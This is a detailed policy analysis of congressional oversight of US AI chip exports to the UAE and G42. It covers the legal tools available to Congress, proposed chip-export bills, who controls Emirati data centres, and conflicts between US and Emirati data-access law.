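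Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, wrote to Lutnick twice within a week. Her letter of 29 July, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), was mostly about the state of BIS. She wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff, and asked how many people had left BIS and whether it could still do what the law required. She also asked for the bureau's 2024 annual report, which it must by law send to Congress. She set a deadline of 12 August.

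On 5 August she asked seven questions about the UAE but set no deadline for answers. She requested copies of any analysis of the country's record as a transit point for goods bound for China and Iran, and of any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence bodies could gain access to G42's chips. She also asked whether other departments had objected to the rule.

Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further on 19 August. In the letter published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026), they asked Lutnick whether the White House had told BIS to upgrade the UAE. They also asked for the documents behind the decision, including any record of dissent, and the text of any agreement or memorandum with the UAE government on export controls or diversion. They gave him until 2 September.

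No reply to any of the three letters appears to be public, and the rule was still in force in early December. In November BIS tightened its rules on Chinese customers who rent chips abroad, but it acted at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Members of Congress may now hear less about disagreements inside the government. Officials had argued over licences for companies such as G42, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official said in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) that the new rule left no room for that debate.

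### The World Liberty Financial investment

The Democrats' suspicions centre on a payment to the president's family business. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. Sheikh Tahnoon backed the vehicle, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Members of the Trump family run World Liberty Financial with relatives of Steve Witkoff, the US special envoy for peace missions.

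The Wall Street Journal made the stake public a year later. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 recorded $263 million from the sale. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, citing press reports, put the Trump family's share at about $187 million, so the two figures probably count different payments. MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using a digital dollar that World Liberty issues.

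Critics infer that the money helped buy access to chips. They point to the order of events: the stake in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon's reported requests for chips in meetings with US officials, the campus agreement in May and licence-free access in 2026. *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, counted at least 10 policy actions since the investment that had benefited the UAE. Kamlager-Dove told the July hearing that it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

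The White House denies any conflict of interest. David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty, said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction and called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false".

The order of events does not settle the matter, because the UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration, which reportedly approved some for G42 in 2024. The Iran war is also a good explanation for the timing of the July 2026 rule. People familiar with the talks told the Journal that Emirati officials had asked the White House for the upgrade after the war began, citing India's better treatment as a precedent. The war cannot explain the May 2025 campus agreement, but by then the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. No public document links the World Liberty money to either decision. The internal records that Kamlager-Dove and Meeks requested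 could show who proposed the upgrade and who opposed it.

A letter from two senators and a lawsuit could also reveal more. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren and Senator Andy Kim asked the Treasury about a review of the stake by the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. In October 2026 a shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival digital dollar, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He alleges a breach of the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars office-holders from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle says it had no part in the suit. Suits over foreign payments to Trump's businesses during his first term ended without a final ruling on what the clause covers.

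### Which legal tools reach the deal?

Congress could override all three arrangements with a new law, but the law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Each of its existing tools covers only part of the deal.

| Tool | Microsoft–G42 agreement | 2025 framework | July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of agreements under the Case-Zablocki Act | No, because the US government is not a party | Probably | No |
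| Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act | No | No | Yes |
| Review of arms sales | No | No | Not for chips |
| Committee requests under export control law | Only for information that BIS holds | Only for information that BIS obtained from companies | Licence files, mostly from before the rule |
| Spending conditions | Not directly | Could stop officials working on it | Could stop BIS renewing G42's access |
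| Subpoenas | Yes, through Microsoft | Yes, but the administration could resist | Yes, but the administration could resist |

### Did Congress receive the 2025 framework?

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the international agreements that the United States makes without a Senate treaty vote. Since 2023 it has also covered some legally non-binding documents that could have a significant effect on foreign policy. Each month the department must send the texts to the leaders of both chambers and their foreign affairs committees. It must publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

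The framework looks like the kind of document the act was meant to cover. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the two countries had "entered into a technology cooperation deal" in May 2025. If the deal took effect then, the State Department should have published the text by mid-September 2025, unless an exception applied. It does not appear to have done so, and there is no public sign that it sent the text to Congress.

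Meeks's letter is indirect evidence that it did not. As the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he should receive such texts, yet 15 months after the announcement he was asking the commerce secretary for them. He may have been looking for other documents, though. The administration could also argue that the framework was not yet final, since security concerns were still holding up the campus deal in autumn 2025.

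The act also requires a non-binding document to be reported if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. Meeks could use this provision, but he wrote to the secretary of commerce, which would not trigger the duty to report.

Promises that G42 made directly to American officials might also fall under the act, because it covers non-binding documents agreed with foreign companies. The secret understanding over G42's Chinese assets could qualify if officials wrote it down. But the act exempts non-binding documents made under intelligence authorities, and a CIA officer handled much of the contact with G42.

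Congress learns much more about nuclear power agreements. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the president must send it the text of a nuclear cooperation agreement, with an assessment of whether the agreement could help to spread nuclear weapons. The agreement cannot take effect until 90 days of continuous session have passed. Congress received the UAE agreement in 2009 and did not block it. Blocking a standard agreement takes a joint resolution that the president can veto, so Congress has little more power to stop one than it has over the July rule. But members can read the terms, hold hearings and ask for changes while the other government is still waiting.

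### Could Congress undo the July rule?

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution. Agencies must submit their rules to Congress, and opponents in the Senate cannot block a vote on the resolution by prolonging debate. The July rule was exempt from public comment, but the act still covers it. If a resolution became law, the rule would be treated as though it had never taken effect, and BIS could not issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. G42 and Microsoft would again need licences for new chips.

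The special procedure is available only for a limited number of days on which Congress sits. Rules that arrive late in a session get a new period in the next one. Whether the July rule qualifies depends on how many days the two chambers sit before they adjourn. If it does, Democrats could use the procedure after they take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a resolution, but overriding a veto with everyone voting takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so they would also need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

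A spending condition may be more practical. Congress often forbids agencies from spending money on particular things. Cutting off money for the whole July rule would achieve little, because exemptions can continue without any action by BIS. But on a literal reading of the rule, BIS must give notice by 6 April 2027 to keep G42 and Core42 exempt, so a ban on spending money on that notice could end their exemption. Congress would have to pass the ban before April, and Trump would find it harder to veto as part of a large funding bill.

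The main bill on chip exports is modelled on the procedure for arms sales, which does not cover AI chips because they are commercial goods licensed by BIS. Under that procedure, the government must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major sale, or 15 days for close allies, and Congress can block the sale by joint resolution. Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions in 50 years, and none has stopped a sale.

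Congress has more influence before it receives formal notice of an arms sale. The State Department usually consults the committees for 20 to 40 days beforehand and generally waits if a chair or senior minority member objects, though it does not have to. In February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel despite an objection. Members could object to arms sales to the UAE until they got answers about chips, but the administration could go ahead with those sales too.

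### Licence files and subpoenas

Export control law requires the Commerce Department to hand over anything it has obtained under the export regulations, including licence applications, if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee requests it. Sen. Warren and Rep. Meeks described this requirement in a letter about firearms exports, which Warren's office published. They invoked it together in December 2025 over sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), published by Meeks's office. Warren invoked it again over chips and China on 23 July 2026.

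Neither of them cited this power in their August letters about the UAE. They mainly asked for the government's own analyses, which are probably not information "obtained" under the regulations. The power should cover G42's licence applications from 2024 and 2025, and any reports the company filed to meet its licence conditions. Members would have to keep confidential material secret unless the full committee voted to release it. The July rule also means there will be few new files on G42 to request.

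A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. Committees normally need the majority's support to issue one, so Democrats will gain that power in January. Several incoming chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said in November that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more about the World Liberty deal.

A committee that wanted the text of the Assurance Agreement could get it most easily from Microsoft, which is an American company and holds a copy. The committee could then publish the text, subject to its own rules. G42 is mostly out of reach in Abu Dhabi, but it would be within reach if it became an American company. Officials can resist for much longer, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official whom a chamber has held in contempt, and House lawsuits over such refusals have taken years.

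### The bills on chip exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sale model to chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In April, Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version that would also require 30 days' notice to Congress, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

The bill would do little to help Congress oversee exports to the UAE. Under the January text, Commerce would have to notify Congress before it licensed chips such as the H200 for a "country of concern", defined as China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and any other state under a US arms embargo that the secretary of state designated. The UAE is not on the list, so Congress would get no notice of chips for G42.

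The January text would also have made some exports to the UAE easier. It exempted approved American cloud companies from certain licences outside the listed countries if they kept ownership and control of the chips. Commerce was to consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries. The bill would therefore have written part of the July rule into law for Microsoft or Oracle in Abu Dhabi, so BIS could not have repealed it.

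The bill's prospects improved sharply in the autumn. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. She had been an executive at a Singapore company already accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties then pressed for the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

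The Senate's defence bill already contained all three (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the version the House had passed contained nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put all three in the final bill, Eastland reports. Her sources said the texts had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

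Parts of the package could affect data centres in the UAE. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes a provision to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad, or to monitor the inventory. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But around the time of Scott's approval, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show US government auditors where its processors are. Core42 might count as one of those companies.

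If the tracking requirement covered chips that need no licence, Washington would have a continuing record of where G42's chips are, which the July rule does not provide. The record would go to the Commerce Department. A committee could ask for it under export control law, but confidentiality would limit what members could tell the public or another government.

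## Who controls the data centres in practice?

Several parties share control over how G42's chips in the UAE are used, which even a complete record of the chips' locations would not show. The Emirati government could close any data centre in the country within a day or two, but it needs American suppliers to keep one useful for years. The United States could make Microsoft, OpenAI or Oracle stop work about as quickly, but US measures against machines that G42 runs itself would take months or years to have much effect.

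### Three levels of compute sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines countries' control over AI compute at three levels: how much of it is on their territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The study covers nine leading public cloud providers, which have about 70 per cent of the world market. It finds that a country can look sovereign at one level and dependent at another, and that the level that matters most depends on what its government wants.

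The UAE is in a strong position on territory, and a mixture of Emirati and American companies runs its data centres. Like most countries, it depends on the United States for chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the infrastructure in the study runs almost entirely on one company's chips.

The framework explains why people can correctly call the Abu Dhabi campus both Emirati and American. But its second level assumes that a data centre has one owner whose nationality matters. At Stargate UAE, the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the operator and the main user could be four different companies. A survey of public clouds, which rent computing to the general market, would also miss a cluster reserved for OpenAI or for an Emirati ministry. And a country cannot tell from the chip supplier's nationality whether it will get the next shipment, since Nvidia is American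 whether it sells to the UAE or to China.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56 per cent. These estimates are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. They also stopped collecting data in 2024, before the two presidents announced the campus.

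An operator's nationality has been called a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for its home government to give orders about a site abroad. A legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on the government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and any international agreements. At the campus, control depends on who holds each part of the operation.

### The layers of control

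| Layer | Microsoft's capacity | Stargate UAE | Capacity that G42 or the UAE government runs for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| Physical security | UAE defends the area; no public evidence of who guards the halls | UAE defends the area; no public evidence of who guards the halls | UAE defends the area; G42 or the agency presumably guards the halls |
| Building | G42 and Khazna built at least some sites; no public evidence of who owns them | Khazna is building it; no public evidence of who will own it | Khazna for G42's sites; no public evidence for the government's |
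| Ownership of the chips | Microsoft, judging by its own statements | **No public evidence**; one outside estimate points to G42 | G42 for the chips it has bought; no public evidence for the government's |
| Daily operation and administrator access | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle, as announced in 2025; no public evidence of how they divide the work | Core42 for G42's cloud; no public evidence for the government's own machines |
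| Chip software and spare parts | Mostly Nvidia; no public evidence of the contract terms | Nvidia; no public evidence of the contract terms | Mostly Nvidia; no public evidence of the contract terms |
| Permission for further exports | US Commerce Department; no licence needed at present | US Commerce Department; no licence needed at present for OpenAI, Oracle or G42 | US Commerce Department; no licence needed at present for G42 or government agencies |
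| Choice of customers | Microsoft, within US rules | Probably OpenAI and Oracle; no public evidence of who approves other cloud providers | G42 or the agency, within US rules |

The Emirati state has the most control over electricity. Zanon reports that two state-backed utilities, Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra specifically to supply data centres. The UAE does not let companies sign contracts with power producers, so an American operator cannot arrange a supply that bypasses the state. It also could not find spare capacity elsewhere in the country. At full load, Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use now.

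SemiAnalysis describes Khazna as G42's colocation arm. A colocation company provides the hall, power and cooling, and its tenants install their own machines. The company can lock the doors or turn off the cooling, but it does not normally have the passwords to the computers.

None of the partners appears to have said who owns the chips in Stargate UAE, and neither OpenAI's launch statement nor the Emirati one names an owner. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)" and the user as OpenAI. The entry, updated on 18 November 2026, also says that reported export agreements suggest "G42 and/or Oracle" can buy 100,000 advanced chips a year. G42's ownership is therefore an inference, and Oracle remains a plausible alternative.

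The plan may also have changed. A reader's comment on IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) quotes a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department did not then plan to approve Nvidia chips for G42, though it might later. The approval G42 received four months later would have covered only about a third of the first 200 megawatts, but the company has not needed a licence since July 2026. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will have cost $37.9 billion by early 2028. Most of such a sum normally goes on computer hardware, whose owner in this project has not been publicly confirmed.

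The people with administrator access control the machines from day to day. They can open and close accounts, install software, see which jobs are running and shut everything down. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. A customer can limit this by encrypting its data and keeping the keys, which S&P Global calls crucial to sovereignty. But the data, like model weights, are usually exposed while in use. Cisco is to provide Stargate UAE with "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device each time they connect. Whoever runs that system will have a say over who can log in, but the launch statement on Mohamed bin Zayed's website does not make clear whether Cisco will run it or only supply it.

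American export controls give Washington only limited power over chips that have already arrived. The exemption in the Federal Register also covers transfers between approved entities, so G42 could apparently give its chips to the Emirati armed forces without American permission. Because BIS enforces its worldwide licence requirement only for certain groups of countries, G42 could probably also send chips to a data centre in France without a licence, but not to one in China.

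### If the UAE took over a site

Police or soldiers could enter any data centre in the Emirates, and the utility could cut its power. Large sites usually have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or two, but new fuel would also have to come through the UAE. The government could therefore close a site almost at once.

Using the machines after a takeover would be harder. An operator that had prepared could close all accounts and delete its encryption keys from abroad within minutes, making stored models and data unreadable. A surprise entry would be riskier for the operator, because a running model's weights are normally unencrypted in the chips' memory. Intruders with enough skill might copy them if they kept the machines on and cut the outside connection first.

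The UAE would then have to wipe the machines and install new software. Core42's engineers already run similar equipment, so this would probably take weeks. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips contain no kill switch, and there is no known technical barrier to restarting them under a new administrator. If Epoch AI is right about Stargate UAE, G42 already owns the chips there and might only have to end the operators' contracts, although these are not public and may protect the operators against that.

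The UAE would lose a great deal by seizing the machines. It could expect to lose access to new chips, repairs and software support, and Microsoft could cut off the cloud services that G42 and parts of the Abu Dhabi government rely on. The UAE would also put its defence partnership at risk while Iran is still threatening the country. It would gain a fixed stock of machines that faster ones would overtake within a few years.

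*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws lessons for AI from states' earlier fight for control of their oil. The comparison helps show why seizing a data centre would gain a state little. An oil field keeps producing after it is nationalised, and its oil can be sold to anyone, whereas a seized data centre needs new parts from the country whose company lost it. Even with oil, Abu Dhabi kept foreign companies as partners when it took majority stakes in its main concessions in the 1970s. A demand that an American operator reserve some capacity for Emirati users seems much more likely than a full takeover.

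In a war or after a serious accident, the UAE could shut down a site for a week without keeping any of the operator's property. It would lose some revenue and goodwill but would not need anyone's help.

### If Washington ordered an American operator to stop

The US government can order American companies to stop work abroad. The president can use emergency economic powers to block dealings with a foreign company, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell an exporter that a particular use of its chips needs a licence. It would be a separate problem if Emirati law required the operator to carry on.

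OpenAI or Oracle could end jobs and close accounts from the United States within hours of deciding to comply with a US order. The companies would probably comply because their executives, their bank accounts and most of their customers are within reach of American courts. They could challenge the order, but ignoring it in the meantime would be risky. Researchers cited by Richardson and colleagues have proposed that governments use operators in this way to enforce AI rules, and also to keep records and carry out verification.

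If American officials made American companies stop work in the UAE, the effect would depend on who owned the chips. Microsoft's chips there would sit idle, and Emirati government offices would lose services that run on them. The chips in Stargate UAE would also sit idle if Oracle owned them. If G42 owned them, it could take back the halls, install its own software and find other customers. American officials would then have stopped OpenAI's work but not the computing, and they would have lost the American operator that could tell them most about it.

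Washington has no American operator it can order to withdraw from the machines that G42 runs itself. It could tell Microsoft to end G42's cloud services, take G42 off the approved list or impose sanctions on it. These measures would hurt G42's business, some of them badly, but its chips would keep running.

A stop order would also harm the United States. OpenAI would lose capacity and Emirati customers, including the state oil company. Other governments, to which American companies are selling AI services marketed as sovereign, would see how quickly an American supplier could leave. The UAE could also slow its promised investments in the United States. Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, and he found a complete reversal of policy hard to imagine. A stop order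 is therefore most credible as a response to a grave violation, such as proven use of the site by the Chinese military.

### If Nvidia ended support

Nothing would stop on the first day. The chips would keep working with the software already on them, and G42 could take parts from broken machines to repair others. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and G42 could replace none of them, a hall of 100,000 would still have about 86,000 after three years:

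100,000 × 0.95³ ≈ 86,000 chips

The failure rate is an assumption, and real losses could be larger because a cabling or cooling fault can disable a whole rack. Security would deteriorate sooner, because without updates the operator would have to leave newly discovered flaws unfixed or write its own repairs, which is difficult without the supplier's source code. New AI models would also gradually become harder to run, because developers write for current software.

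The larger loss would be access to the next generation of chips. AMD and Qualcomm need American approval too, and buying Chinese chips instead would undo G42's break with Huawei.

The UAE has more choice in AI models than in hardware. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Think with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, building it on Qwen, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. MGX has also invested in the French AI developer Mistral. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* cites both as signs that the UAE is hedging. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the opposite in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026): "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." He was talking about American technology as a whole, and he appears to be right about advanced chips.

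Nvidia would have little reason to stop supporting such a large customer unless the US government told it to. Ending support is therefore mainly a tool for Washington, and a slow one, but it would affect all three kinds of capacity, including the machines G42 runs for itself. Nvidia would lose sales, and other countries would have a reason to look for a different supplier.

### Could G42 become an American company?

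A change in G42's ownership could give the US government some of the authority it now lacks over Emirati-run machines. The July 2026 rule gives G42 and Core42 until April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" or reapply for licence-free access.

In the rule, BIS calls Microsoft and the other seven American recipients "U.S.-headquartered", but it uses a different term for what G42 should become. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* treats the two terms as equivalent, while Akin Gump, another law firm, leaves "U.S. companies" in quotation marks. The difference may just be careless drafting, but it leaves BIS free to accept almost any arrangement.

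In September 2026, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks on selling a majority stake in G42 to American companies, though EnterpriseAM notes that it named no possible buyer. On 3 September, 财联社's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese financial news service, said that G42 had held exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars and might follow other state-linked Emirati companies in seeking outside finance. Raising that money would not necessarily mean selling control. No deal appears to have been announced by early December.

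The possible forms would give American investors and officials very different amounts of control:

| Form | What would change | What might stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation in a US state | American courts and agencies could reach the parent company more easily | Sheikh Tahnoon's control, the managers and the sites |
| Sale of a majority to American investors | American owners could appoint most of the board | Emirati managers, if the investors were passive |
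| A separate, American-controlled unit for sensitive work | An American board would oversee the chips or the cloud business | Emirati control of the rest of G42 |
| A US government stake or special share | Washington could veto named decisions | Private ownership and daily management |

EnterpriseAM raises the first three as possibilities. The last extends its point that the Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government special rights over the company. Nobody has reported that Washington has proposed a stake or a golden share in G42.

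For the UAE, the main argument against American ownership is both commercial and political. G42 offers governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning the use of its computing with the same legal and political control they would have over their own machines. American law lets investigators with a warrant demand data that an American company holds abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's central sales argument, which he summed up as "we are not subject to US laws".

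Leber's argument is strongest for a customer whose main fear is an American warrant. It is weaker for one that fears being cut off, because G42 already depends on American chips and Microsoft's cloud. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that sovereignty products from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often rearrange a customer's dependence. They can improve a country's control over parts of its AI systems but leave it "structurally dependent" on the sellers in the long term, according to CIO Dive's account of the study. Much the same applies to a service that G42 builds with those companies' products. G42 could keep part of its offer after a sale by letting customers hold their own encryption keys.

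The Emirati leadership also has reasons to accept. Lasting access to chips is probably worth more to G42 than the sales it would lose, and American investors would share the cost of the campus. If BIS then treated G42 like the other American companies, Khazna would presumably be able to get chips without a licence too. But Sheikh Tahnoon would have to give up some control of the company that holds sensitive Emirati data, and the UAE would lose its best evidence that a country outside the United States and China can be a major AI power.

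Washington's interests are mixed as well. It would gain a company that it could question and punish at home, and the deadline gives it something to bargain with in wider talks about investment and defence. But some in Washington doubt that a good military partner is necessarily a safe place for chips, a point Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made in the Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. A purely formal change would do little to address this concern. If G42 registered in Delaware but kept the same managers in Abu Dhabi, BIS could classify it as American while the same people controlled access to its systems.

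Pushing too hard would be risky for the administration. Microsoft and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. Emirati funds have also invested in leading American AI developers, whose performance affects the American stock market. June Park, a political economist affiliated with Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure G42. She expected the "gray area" to last as long as the United States saw a commercial interest and no evidence of risk.

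## What happens when US and UAE law make conflicting demands on an operator?

American companies in the UAE are already subject to US warrants, and G42 would be too if it became an American company. A US court can order Microsoft to hand over data that it holds in Abu Dhabi, while Emirati law may forbid Microsoft to release it. The two countries do not appear to have an agreement on which demand takes priority. An operator facing both demands would probably obey the US court in the end. If an international inspector asked for the same data, the operator would have good reason to refuse, because neither government would punish it for refusing.

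### What the CLOUD Act covers

Until 2018 it was unclear whether an American warrant reached data stored abroad. Judge Carney recounts in *Microsoft v. U.S.* that Microsoft refused to carry out a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Ireland, and a trial court held it in contempt. Her appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then ruled it moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

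Under the U.S. *CLOUD Act* (2018), a provider must disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) explains that this test replaced location as the deciding factor. The test doesn't depend on who owns the data either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* adds that a parent company may control data held by a foreign subsidiary, depending on the facts. Microsoft therefore couldn't count on an Emirati subsidiary to protect data from disclosure if its engineers in America could retrieve them.

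The act covers companies that offer communications services or sell storage and processing to the public, including Microsoft and Oracle through their clouds. It might not cover a cluster that OpenAI used only to train its own models, but prosecutors could still subpoena OpenAI's records. A company generally has to produce subpoenaed records even if it keeps them abroad.

A foreign company can receive such an order if it has enough contact with the United States for a court to have jurisdiction over it. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York State, and G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already has US-based entities. Some American orders might therefore reach G42 today, which weakens its claim to offer computing outside American law. A court could still decide that a business in New York had too little to do with a customer's data in Abu Dhabi.

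Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, prosecutors generally need a warrant for the contents of a customer's files. For most other records about a customer, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, payment details and session times.

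Usage logs fall into the last two groups if they concern a particular customer. Model weights are a harder case. The statute covers material that a service holds for a customer and created by processing what the customer sent, which fairly describes a model that a ministry trained on its own data in Microsoft's cloud. But Congress wrote those words in 1986, and no court appears to have applied them to a model. The operator's own weights are not customer data, so prosecutors would have to demand them as company records.

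A customer that kept its own encryption keys would protect its stored files from such an order, but not the logs, which the operator produces itself.

American officials could not use the act for routine checks of a data centre. They must be investigating a suspected crime, and the Justice Department says the act does not permit indiscriminate collection. An order for the logs of every customer in a data hall would probably fail.

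### Intelligence law and export records

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies require providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, who could include Emirati officials using an American company's services. The law lapsed in June 2026, but a court had approved another year of collection in March, and providers must still comply, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That year ends on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A privacy advocate says in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, and that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge.

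If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, US agencies could still seek individual court orders under other parts of FISA, which did not lapse, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026). Those orders require more evidence about each target.

A ministry's emails are plainly communications, and its employees' chats with an AI model probably are too. A log showing that a job ran on 5,000 chips for a month is less clearly a communication. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the court works largely in secret. Its March opinion was still unpublished in late October, six weeks after a legal deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Secrecy also limits the value of this power for verification, because the US government might learn a great deal about a data centre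 in Abu Dhabi but be unwilling to tell another government how it knew.

BIS's power to demand export records adds little here, because those records don't have to show what a customer did with the chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives operators a reason to document who their customers are, so BIS may learn more from later demands.

| US power | Customers' messages and files | Usage logs | Model weights | The machines |
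|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act and the older statute it amended | Yes, usually with a warrant | Yes, if they concern a particular customer | Probably, if they belong to a customer | No |
| Ordinary subpoena for company records | Not the usual route | Yes, for the company's own use | Possibly, if they belong to the operator | No |
| Section 702 | Yes, for foreign targets abroad | Unclear | Doubtful | No |
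| Export record demand | No | Only if they form part of the export records | Only if they form part of the export records | No, but BIS can ask to visit |

### What Emirati law can forbid or demand

The UAE's 2021 data protection law could be an obstacle to an American order, but it exempts government data and companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws. For private customers' personal data on the mainland, the law gives the UAE Data Office power to audit companies and fine them, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026).

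Harsher laws protect government data. The 2021 cybercrime law makes disclosing confidential government data without permission an offence punishable by prison and a fine. The penal code punishes people who give defence secrets to a foreign state more severely. How much these laws cover depends on what counts as confidential. The armed forces' logs almost certainly would, but those of a public booking website might not.

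The telecoms regulator has also issued security rules for government bodies and companies that run critical services. An operator that broke those rules would be more likely to lose business than to have staff imprisoned. The regulator also licenses the networks that carry data out of the country, so the state could interrupt a transfer if it found out in time.

Responsibility for these rules may be shifting. On 14 June 2026 the UAE government announced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority to bring oversight of AI, data and digital government into one federal body, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* (2026). An operator might then need the authority's permission to release data, though the state security service would presumably decide sensitive cases.

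The UAE has two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, each with its own commercial law, courts and data protection regulator. Under the Dubai zone's law, a company may answer a foreign authority's request for personal data, but it should check that the request is valid and proportionate and seek assurances about how the authority will treat the data. Federal criminal law, including the law on cybercrime and state secrets, applies in both zones. An operator that signed its contracts through a company in Abu Dhabi Global Market could settle commercial disputes there, but its engineers could still be prosecuted under federal law. The campus appears to lie outside both zones.

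Emirati demands can also conflict with American law. Emirati authorities can order an operator's local staff to produce data, and can enter the building if the staff refuse. But American law generally bars American providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to a foreign government. Salgado (2025), in *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, says that some governments have responded by harassing or arresting companies' employees, though the passage does not name the UAE.

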